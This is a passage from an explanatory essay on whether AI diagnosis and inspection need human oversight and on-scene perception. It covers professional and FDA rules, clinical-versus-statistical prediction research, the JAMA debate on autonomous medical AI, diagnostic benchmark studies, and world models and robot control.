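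Engineers in the United States work under rules on "responsible charge", which generally means direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who only reviews drawings after somebody else has finished them has not been in responsible charge. That would rule out only approving an AI system's finished design, but an engineer could control a design from start to finish without visiting the site.

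Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers will have to build the systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have led them to reject it. The article has no general requirement that overseers gather their own evidence.

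The AMA, the WMA and the engineering rules rely heavily on accountability, the College on clinical reasoning and ethics, and the AI Act on preventing harm. None of the five relies mainly on physical perception, so their main reasons would still hold if AI had better sensors. A doctor could also comply with the medical policies, at least as worded, by reading the same chart as the model and signing the result.

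Bridge inspection is an exception because one of its requirements does rest on perception. US federal rules require a hands-on inspection of certain steel tension members whose failure could bring down a bridge. However, this requirement covers who looks at the steel, not who makes the final decision, and it has nothing to do with AI.

### The American rule on images and signals

American law treats software that takes in images or signals differently from software that works from text. The distinction helps decide which programs count as medical devices and so come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016, Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The guidance, which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, is not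 binding, although the statute is.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that software must meet all four of the statute's conditions to qualify. In plain terms, which draw partly on AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, they are:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that acquires signals.
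2. It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Software can meet the first condition and still use some instrument readings. AGG explains that the FDA treats repeated or sequential measurements as a "pattern", but not a single measurement at one point in time. Software that uses one blood pressure reading from a chart can therefore remain exempt, but software that analyses a continuous heart trace cannot.

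If a hospital's software reads the note about the woman with back pain and suggests possible diagnoses to her doctor, it could be exempt, provided it also meets the other conditions. If the doctor adds a scan of her spine and the software analyses the image, the software is a device. If the doctor instead pastes in a radiologist's written report of the same scan, the exemption may well still apply. So the software's legal status depends partly on whether a person has already described the image in writing.

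The FDA's 2022 guidance came even closer to setting the boundary at what people can put into words. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the FDA interpreted "medical information about a patient" as the type of information people normally communicate in a clinical conversation. The 2026 version is more concrete. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* lists demographics, symptoms and certain test results among the information that qualifies as medical information about a patient.

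The law therefore puts stricter rules on systems that perceive than on many that do not. A plausible reason is that a doctor can compare a written recommendation with a guideline, but cannot easily check how software weighed the pixels in a scan. That would justify extra scrutiny of image software, but it would not show that text software is safer. Text software is often missing more of the evidence, and the fourth condition does little to correct this. A doctor who reviews the software's reasons will see what information it used and how, but will not learn from them that the woman's legs are weak.

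The exemption does assume that the software advises a professional rather than the patient directly. The training organisation CITI Program notes that decision support for patients and caregivers generally remains a device. In an ordinary clinic, the professional can examine the patient, but none of the four conditions requires it.

### Whether a better record would be enough

One objection to the practitioners' view is that hospitals and builders can improve their records. The chart could have a line for leg strength, and the plumber could photograph the joist. The model could also collect some of the information itself. Topol's *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* describes two research systems that do this by questioning the patient. MIRA handles an emergency visit from assessment to plan of action, and AMIE covers three outpatient visits. However, both handle only text, so they miss tone of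 voice and nonverbal communication.

Practitioners can reply that an observer must first know what to record. A form covers only the signs its designers foresaw, and a model's questions are limited to the possibilities the conversation has suggested. This reply is not very convincing for leg weakness, because a nurse with a good checklist could test for it and record the result. It is much more convincing for the bruise or the notch in the joist, which nobody had a reason to ask about.

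Longer forms also take time. Verghese says that doctors already spend up to two hours entering data for every hour with patients. Each extra box leaves less time for looking at the patient, and a hurried doctor may fill it in without looking. Verghese still thinks AI could advance medicine if technology worked for doctors and not the other way round. Software that took over the typing might give them more time at the bedside.

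But the person who fills a gap in the evidence need not be a doctor or make the final decision. An experienced nurse who notices the bruise and records it gives the model the missing information, just as she would for a doctor who had not examined the patient.

The best argument for keeping the two jobs together is that each finding in an examination affects where the examiner looks next. A doctor who sees the woman struggle out of her chair will test her legs, then check whether she has lost any feeling, then ask about her bladder. A model could direct a nurse through the same steps, but it would depend on the nurse to report the first finding, and she might not mention the woman's struggle unless she already suspected that it mattered.

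Even so, missing facts make a judgement worse only when they would have changed it, and a judgement from an incomplete record can sometimes be better than one from the bedside. In CMAJ Podcasts' *AI versus physicians*, general internist Amol Verma discusses his evaluation of ChartWatch, a Toronto early warning system that uses hospital records to flag patients who may be about to deteriorate. In that evaluation, the system identified patients at risk significantly better than physicians' assessments alone, even though only the physicians could go and look at the patients.

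## The view that AI alone will judge better than supervised AI

Researchers were reporting results like ChartWatch's long before modern AI. Such results support an argument against expert oversight. If a system judges better than an expert, letting the expert change its answers may mostly make them worse.

### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. The clinicians could weigh the facts however they liked, while the formula gave each fact a fixed weight. In all but one of the studies, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

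William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which covers 136 studies from medicine and psychology. On average, mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person. An interview lets a clinician see the person's face and hear their tone of voice, so this result counts against the assumption that meeting a patient must help.

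However, these studies mainly compared ways of combining facts that people had already gathered. Some of those facts were clinicians' ratings of what they had observed. A formula might combine a child's limpness, temperature and pulse rate better than a doctor would, but somebody still has to notice that the child is limp.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose it predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the observer should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is on-scene evidence, and Meehl's example is close to the practitioners' argument for examining the patient.

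However, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who were free to override a formula saw too many "broken legs", or exceptions to it, and made more mistaken changes than correct ones.

### The essay in JAMA

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla apply similar reasoning to language models. They were responding partly to Robert Wachter's book *A Giant Leap*. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors think AI alone will probably be better.

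They limit this claim to cognitive work and think AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: eliciting medically relevant information, listing the diagnoses that could explain it (the differential diagnosis), choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they exclude physical procedures such as surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy, which current robots cannot perform on their own.

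A physical examination falls partly on each side of that line. Pressing on a sore chest is a physical act, but doctors do it to elicit medically relevant information, which is the first of the five tasks.

Their claim that doctors' corrections will worsen an AI that is consistently better than the doctors are rests partly on reviews of human-AI teams. They also point out that people tend to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. They add that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skills, as researchers have already observed among endoscopists.

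This could happen because, as noted earlier, oversight reduces harm only if *hc* is greater than *n*. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers would cause harm, and a doctor catches 30 of them but makes 20 good answers harmful. The number of harmful answers falls from 100 to 90. If a better model gives only 40 harmful answers, and the doctor still catches three in ten and still makes 20 good answers harmful, the number rises from 40 to 48.

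This example assumes that the doctor catches the same share of errors from both models. The share could fall if the better model's remaining errors are harder to spot. It could also rise if those errors come mostly from facts missing from the record and the doctor can see the patient. A model's higher average accuracy is not enough to predict which will happen.

The authors also use chess as a precedent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers. But a chess computer has the complete position, so its human partner can't add any information about it. A doctor who sees the patient in person may notice something the chart left out.

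The essay forecasts that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted by Axios. Its authors call the prospect of AI alone giving better care "unsettling" but think it probable. The forecast is about technical readiness, but epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, points out that payment, regulation and liability still assume that a clinician is involved.

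Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. According to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes Curai as an online service that treats patients with AI but keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Curai therefore still uses the hybrid arrangement that Neal Khosla expects AI to surpass.

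These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, though they don't show that it is wrong. In one study the authors cite, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. In another study, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians. However, those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors normally use for such cases.

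Critics have also asked whether better answers lead to better health. An internist writing in The Blaze, in *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026), objects that none of the studies is a blinded, placebo-controlled trial with hard clinical endpoints. That standard is too strict, since there is no obvious placebo for a doctor. The evidence cited for this view does include one randomised trial, in which patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. But reaching a dose quickly is only a step in treatment, and Ranji warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that improving such steps has often failed to improve patients' health.

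### Doctors and a model with the same notes

The study of emergency patients that Rodman co-wrote is a better test than most because it used real records. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) examined 76 cases from a Boston emergency department at three points in each patient's visit: triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; the emergency doctor's first assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care.

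At each of the three stages, a model from OpenAI's o1 series and two attending physicians, who are fully trained senior doctors, listed likely diagnoses from the same text in the record. Other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The model did at least as well as the attending physicians at every stage. Its lead was largest at triage, where it found the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 55.3 and 50.0 per cent for the two physicians, according to epocrates.

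That is 51 patients for the model, against 42 and 38 for the two doctors. Two doctors are a small sample of the profession. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that doctors who tried to guess which lists came from the AI could not tell.

The model often reached a nearly correct diagnosis from a few lines of triage notes. This counts against the strong claim that a model cannot judge a real case without perceiving the patient. The model's lead was also largest when the record contained the least information, which suggests that missing information does not always give humans an advantage.

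Like the model, the two physicians could not see the patients, so they lacked the advantage on which the argument from perception rests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model would beat a doctor at the bedside.

The task was narrower than some headlines implied. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the model gave a second opinion on paper and did not make decisions in real time or manage any patients. Brodeur's team titled their 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but dropped "superhuman" from the version in *Science*.

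MIRA, a newer research system that handles an emergency visit through text, has a similar lead on simulated records. It reached the right diagnosis in 87.8 per cent of 311 cases, compared with 78.1 per cent for physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

### Why a study of 21 models seemed to find the opposite

Two weeks before the emergency study appeared in *Science*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) at the Mass General Brigham hospital group published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, which seems to contradict it directly. They tested 21 models on 29 written cases from a medical reference manual, releasing each case in stages, first basic details and symptoms, then examination findings and laboratory results. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models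 named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time once they had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80 per cent of the time.

Differences in scoring probably explain much of the contradiction. Brodeur's scorers checked whether a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it, so a wrong suggestion elsewhere on the list did not count against it. Rao and colleagues used questions with several correct options, and failed any answer that missed a correct option or included an incorrect one.

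Suppose the woman with fever and back pain has an infection beside her spine, and a model suggests a kidney infection and a spinal infection. That answer would be a success under Brodeur's method because it includes the right diagnosis. It would be a failure in Rao's study if the answer key also included a kidney stone.

Under the stricter rule, a model can fail most questions even if it judges most options correctly. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.2), so its failure rate will be about 80 per cent.

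The study's figures suggest that many of the failures were near misses. On its ordinary accuracy measure, the models scored only about 8 percentage points lower on questions about the differential diagnosis than on questions about which tests to order. Overall accuracy for the 21 models ranged from 81 to 90 per cent.

Rao and colleagues' summary score also makes the models look less accurate than they were. They plotted each model's accuracy in five categories as the corners of a pentagon, then measured the pentagon's area as a share of the largest possible. Because area grows with the square of length, a model that was 88 per cent accurate in every category would score only about 0.77. The best model, Grok 4, scored 0.78.

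Differences between the models are a less likely explanation. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, which probably worsened some models' performance. But the 21 models included OpenAI's o1, and a model from the same series did well in the emergency study.

The strict rule is useful because it captures a problem that Brodeur's measure would miss. In an interview for Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, who led the research, said that a poor differential diagnosis can lead to unnecessary tests, or delay a stroke patient's care by an hour while doctors rule out diagnoses that should never have been on the list.

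Succi went further and said that the models still can't reason with limited information the way a doctor can. The study doesn't support that comparison, because it compared the models only with one another. Doctors given the same questions might also have failed most of them under an all-or-nothing rule.

*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a September 2026 study of prenatal diagnosis, did include doctors. The models matched or beat a mid-career physician on the exam as a whole, but on questions built around a patient's case, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than the chief physician. Whether AI is "consistently better than physicians" can therefore depend on which physician takes the test. The chief physician's advantage may have come from years of seeing patients, but it did not come from seeing the patients in these cases, because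 everyone worked from written questions.

The scoring problem can also favour the models. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter about Brodeur's study, allenlimd argues that a 55-point gap on a set of treatment-planning cases cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. A scoring system that gives a point for each sensible item tends to reward the longest answer, even if its reasoning is no better, and a model can write a long answer without getting tired.

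### Wachter's reply about curated facts

In his reply to the JAMA essay, Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform humans in diagnosis and management when somebody has already selected the relevant facts for it, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he objects that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a physician has to draw them out. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did substantially worse when lay people described the case than when it received a prepared vignette.

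Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered him in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They object that the lay people in the Oxford study were describing someone else's case. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", which a person who had the headache would not do. They also cite a study of 461 real online visits in which the AI questioned patients itself and its treatment recommendations scored better than the physicians'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* cautions that the complaints were simple and that the AI made no recommendation in 21 per cent of cases.

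Their most detailed evidence that AI can collect facts comes from an earlier version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE and primary care physicians each questioned patient actors by text. Specialist physicians then rated how well each had taken the patient's history.

| Part of the history | AMIE rated favourably | Physicians rated favourably |
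|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Symptoms in other parts of the body | 88% | 35% |
| Past medical history | 85% | 50% |
| Family history | 50% | 21% |
| Medication history | 68% | 45% |

These large differences count against the idea that only a doctor can ask the right questions. They may exaggerate AMIE's advantage, though, because most physicians are not used to taking a history by typing. AMIE scored lowest on asking about family history, which would have revealed the sister's cancer in Chida's story about the worried woman, but the physicians scored even lower.

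Other models may not question patients as well. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), a later paper on AMIE, cites tests in which general-purpose models became considerably less accurate when they had to gather the facts themselves. The tests used AI systems in place of patients.

The supplement also describes a small study in which AMIE questioned real patients before urgent care appointments. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Assessors rated the treatment plans without knowing who had written them, and found AMIE's similar in quality to the physicians', with no significant difference in safety. These results are encouraging for AMIE, but they do not show that AI alone is better than supervised AI.

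A commentary on the physician Vinay Prasad's website takes Wachter's objection further. It claims that in every study where a model beat physicians, an expert had first assembled and checked the case. The emergency study is an exception, because its cases came from a real department's working notes.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's answer is convincing for facts that patients know and can describe. The person with the headache knows how bad it is, and a system that asks good follow-up questions may well find out. Their answer is much less convincing for signs that patients can't observe in themselves. The feverish toddler cannot report that she looks unwell, and a man having a stroke may not realise that his speech is slurred.

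### What each side concedes

Wachter now concedes more than he did in his first reply. He expects that AI will eventually be able to accurately summarize the problem in a messy, real-world case, which many doctors had thought would remain a human skill. He still argues that physicians bring other things to an encounter, and that patients will probably continue to value them.

He illustrates this with doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace them, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Similarly, a doctor who is no longer needed for the diagnosis may still be the right person to deliver a grave prognosis. This is a good argument for keeping doctors, but like the argument from comfort, it does not depend on perception.

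Emanuel and his co-authors concede in the essay that most of their evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that language models remain unpredictable in some adversarial tests, in which researchers deliberately try to make them fail. They also acknowledge that a few recent studies found that physicians matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with atypical features. These findings suggest that a doctor's corrections could still help with unusual patients.

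They reject the comparison with doormen because keeping doormen in their jobs rarely causes deaths. They write that doctors in the United States misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15 and 35 per cent of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for their age. These figures show that doctors make many mistakes, but not how many the same doctors would make if they worked with a good AI system.

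Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a comparison with driving. They claim that cars with human drivers and automatic safety features kill 70 per cent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. Even if that figure is right, a Waymo car has cameras, radar and laser sensors pointed at the road throughout the journey, while a language model with a patient's chart has only what somebody else wrote down about the patient.

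## The view that sensors or new architectures will remove the limit

A hospital could give a language model some of the kinds of sensors a Waymo car has by putting cameras and microphones at the bedside. People who expect technology to remove the limit agree that more sensors would help, but they disagree about whether today's models could make good use of them.

Some people think transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, mainly need more kinds of sensory input and more data to overcome the limit. A transformer repeatedly updates each item in a sequence based on the others, and the items can represent pieces of an image or a sound as well as words. Others think a system trained to predict text or pixels will never form a working model of the physical world. The best-known of them is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks.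 Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who built the image collection ImageNet, partly agrees with him.

If the first camp is right, a hospital could safely use AI to assess the feverish child once it had a camera in the room and a model trained on enough video. In the second camp's view, the hospital would have to wait for a new architecture, because current models couldn't make enough sense of what the camera records.

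Both camps have money at stake. Fortune (2026) reports that a growing number of AI entrepreneurs are working on "world models", which teach AI systems how to react in a physical environment. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build one kind, and Li's World Labs is building another. Quartz calls world models a side bet because the largest investments still go to companies that scale up language models.

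### How a transformer takes in a picture

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on text, images and video together. The simplest design they tried takes in a video frame as follows.

1. Software shrinks the frame to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It cuts the frame into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches.
3. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each patch is a list of 588 numbers. The model multiplies this list by a table of learned weights to get a vector, which is another list of numbers, of the same length as the vectors it uses for words.
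4. The 256 vectors join the word vectors in one sequence, and the transformer updates them all together. The word "pale" in a question can then affect how the model processes a patch of cheek.

The default design replaces steps 2 and 3 with a separate image encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures into useful vectors. The simple design was clearly worse at generating images, but not much worse at answering questions about them.

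Detail is lost at the first step, when the software shrinks the image. If it reduces a 12-megapixel photograph of a beam to about 50,000 pixels, each remaining pixel stands for about 240 of the original ones, and a crack a few pixels wide blends into the clean steel around it.

Video also loses detail between frames. The team sampled its videos at one frame per second. If a sick child were breathing regularly at 40 breaths a minute, which is fast, those frames would show her chest in the same positions as if she were breathing at 20, so the model could not tell the two rates apart.

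One research team chose these settings. A system can cut a large photograph into tiles and process each at full size, or sample more frames, but it then has to process many more vectors. This loss of detail therefore comes from a decision about cost, and a hospital that needed to count breaths could pay for a faster frame rate.

### The case for keeping the transformer

The first camp hopes that video can supply what text leaves out. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video captures important information about the physical world that is hard to express in language, and that researchers have used it much less than text. This directly addresses the worry about tacit knowledge, because a camera can record a face even when no one can describe it.

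Tong and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that one model can learn from both text and video. Adding raw video to the training text had little effect on how well the model predicted text. It did slightly better on one collection of held-out text and slightly worse on another that differed more from the training data. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared models of six sizes and likewise found that visual content barely changed how well they learned from pure text.

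That result is less encouraging than it first appears. If understanding sentences about the world required seeing it, one might expect a model trained on visual data to predict those sentences noticeably better. However, the measure averages all kinds of text, so an improvement on the few sentences that depend on how a limp child looks might not show up.

The evidence for transfer between kinds of data is more positive. The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video* reports that the team trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. (A token is one item in the sequence, such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image.) Other models got 20 billion tokens of that material, plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text. Each of these models did better than the one trained only on questions and answers.

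The team also tested whether the model could predict the results of movement. They gave it the current view and a text instruction, and it had to produce the next view. It performed competitively when its training included only 1 per cent of the usual navigation data. It also produced a plausible sequence of views for "get out of the shadow!", although it had never trained on instructions of that kind.

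This is far from predicting what will happen to a patient, but it is evidence against the claim that a transformer cannot learn to predict the consequences of actions at all.

Vision needs a great deal of data, though. The team worked out the best model size, *N*, and amount of training data, *D*, for a given computing budget. In ordinary transformers, the best *D* grew roughly as *N* to the power 1.13 for language and 1.70 for vision. The ratio of visual data to text data therefore grows as *N* to the power 0.57, so it rises about 14-fold for a model 100 times larger and about 51-fold for one 1,000 times larger.

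A "mixture of experts" design, in which the model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, reduced the problem. The exponents reported for this design imply that the relative need grows only about 5 times and 10 times over the same ranges. The gap narrows because the design needs more text as it grows, not because it needs less visual data. All these figures extrapolate from models with a few billion parameters to ones hundreds of times larger, so they indicate little more than the direction of the trend.

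More training data also improves performance on some tasks more than others. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that scores on many common image tests levelled off at around 100 billion examples, while scores on tasks involving less common concepts kept improving. The signs that matter most in a clinic or on a bridge are often rare, so they may be among the last things a model learns from general data.

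### Why LeCun expects prediction of pixels to fail

According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun told an audience in April that current AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." He mainly objects that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions, which he thinks might make those actions dangerous. As he defines it, a world model takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A system with one can compare several actions before taking any.

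He doesn't think a system can get there by predicting video pixel by pixel. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his example of a camera panning across a room, where the model can't reliably predict what will come into view. If the next wall is equally likely to be red or blue, and training penalises the squared error of each pixel, the best single prediction is purple, which is certain to be wrong. Averaging like this over a whole frame produces a blur.

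Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possibility and drawing it in detail. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports LeCun's objection that they invent plausible details to do so. An invented wall is harmless in a film, but it would be dangerous if a system invented clean steel for the hidden side of a beam and an engineer took the picture as evidence.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the missing part and leaves out the pixels. V-JEPA 2, which his former team at Meta released in 2025, learns from video in roughly this way:

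1. Software hides large blocks of a video clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible parts into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the vectors for those blocks.
4. Another copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the actual vectors for the hidden blocks. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual vectors.

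If the encoder gave every clip the same vectors, prediction would be perfect but useless. To discourage this, the second copy of the encoder takes its settings from a slow running average of the first encoder's settings, rather than learning directly from the error.

The encoder helps determine what the vectors contain, so it can drop unpredictable details, such as the path of each droplet when a bottle falls, while keeping what it can predict, such as the fall itself. To control a robot, Meta's researchers added a version that also takes the robot's movements as input, and trained it on under 62 hours of robot video. This version predicts the results of different sequences of movements and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal.

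This seems a sensible way to learn how objects behave, but it is risky for inspection and diagnosis, because the details that matter to an expert may be hard to predict from their surroundings. A hairline crack, for example, cannot be predicted from the rest of a sound-looking beam, so an encoder that keeps only predictable structure may discard it. Further training on labelled cracks could correct this if the encoder's output still contains information about them.

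LeCun says AMI's models can already detect physically impossible events in video. He also points out that there are no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that no machine can do what a house cat does. But these failures aren't evidence against transformers in particular, since nobody has built a domestic robot with JEPA either.

His own work does not fit neatly into one camp. He is one of the senior authors of *Beyond Language Modeling*, whose model is a transformer, but for images its default version predicts the vectors of an image encoder, which a separate decoder turns back into pixels. The model is therefore a compromise between the two designs, and he and his co-authors expect the boundary between multimodal models and world models to blur.

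### The four-year-old and the internet

LeCun's best-known argument for learning from video is about how much data it provides. In Paris in 2026, he said that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision alone.

Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an older version of the calculation with a very different result. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and has two optic nerves with about a million fibres each. If each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, the nerves carry a little over 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, about 50 times more than the text used to train the biggest language models of the time. At one byte per second per fibre, the total falls to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

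The answer therefore depends heavily on the rate at which the senses deliver data, which is uncertain. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) estimates that the brain receives about 474 kilobits per second from all the senses. Over the same 16,000 hours, that would be about 3.4 × 10¹² bytes, a thirtieth of LeCun's later figure for vision alone.

Critics also object that visual data are redundant, because one second of a nursery wall looks much like the next. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* replies that the text in training collections is redundant too. LeCun considers redundancy an advantage, because a system can learn by predicting one part of its input from another only if the parts are related.

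A more serious difficulty is that people blind from birth receive almost none of these visual data, yet they reason and use language as well as sighted people do. The volume of visual input therefore cannot be what makes human intelligence possible, although it may well explain how people learn to judge by eye. A child is also born with a brain shaped by evolution and chooses what to look at, pick up and drop, whereas a model trained on recorded video cannot make such choices.

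Even if the totals are right, they aren't evidence for a new architecture. Someone who favours transformers can accept that children learn physics from what they see and conclude that companies should train transformers on more video.

### Li's objection to sequences

In *From Words to Worlds*, a post on her Substack newsletter, Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She thinks models need spatial intelligence, the ability to represent where things are, how they relate and what will happen if something moves.

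Her technical objection is to treating video as a sequence of tokens. A transformer that receives a video as a long line of patches has no built-in record that the chair in frame 3 is the same one seen from behind in frame 40. She says this makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a short video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago. World Labs has built a model that ties each stored frame to a position in space, so it can look up what was there.

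A similar problem could arise on a hospital ward. A system that monitors the ward all night would need to identify the patient now by the window as the one who was struggling to stand two hours earlier.

Li and LeCun both want a model that predicts the next state of the world from an action. But Li wants it to generate complete, consistent worlds that people can look at and explore, while LeCun thinks generating the details is a mistake. Given this disagreement, it is too early to say that researchers know which new architecture would remove the limit.

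Li expects AI monitoring to support patients and caregivers in hospitals, and she writes that AI must augment human capability, not replace it. She could still oppose leaving decisions to a machine even if it had the spatial intelligence she wants.

### From pictures to movements

A camera can show an AI system the doctor's office, but the system needs a body and a way to control it to press on a sore chest. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, turns both into vectors as described above, and outputs commands for a robot's joints. It repeats this with new images many times during a task.

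Engineers have produced the commands in two main ways. RT-2, a model that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and gives each step a token, so it outputs a small shift of the hand much as it would a word. Physical Intelligence's model π0 starts from random numbers and refines them into a short run of smooth movements.

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, one model plans the task and passes each step to a second, which turns vision and language into movement. The company's own tests gave these results:

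| Task | Robot hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting parts precisely | Two-fingered gripper on a fixed arm | 89.6% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper on a fixed arm | 74.2% |
| Picking objects off a table | Humanoid, Inspire hand | 68.4% |
| Picking objects off the floor | Humanoid, Inspire hand | 45.7% |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Humanoid, Sharpa hand | 92% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Humanoid, Sharpa hand | 36% |
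| Closing a ziplock bag | Humanoid, Sharpa hand | 40% |

People rely on touch more when screwing in a light bulb, the harder of the two tasks, than when unscrewing one. They have to line up the threads and feel them catch, and a camera captures little of this because the hand and the socket hide it. Unscrewing the bulb needs much less care. Touch may not fully explain the difference between the two results.

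Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than the previous version's in laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, including work with a pipette. These are relative gains, so doubling a success rate of 36 per cent would still leave 28 per cent of attempts failing.

Humanoid robots with the system also reached 96 per cent success at Mercedes-Benz plants. UA.News describes the work as assembling components, but kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes an easier task, in which the robots took parts from shared bins and laid them in trays in the order the assembly line needed.

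A failure rate of 4 per cent means one mistake in 25 attempts. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that the remaining gap would be hard to close. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, added that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. A medical examination needs both, because the doctor has to press correctly and each patient's body is different.

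### Why touch and smell lag behind

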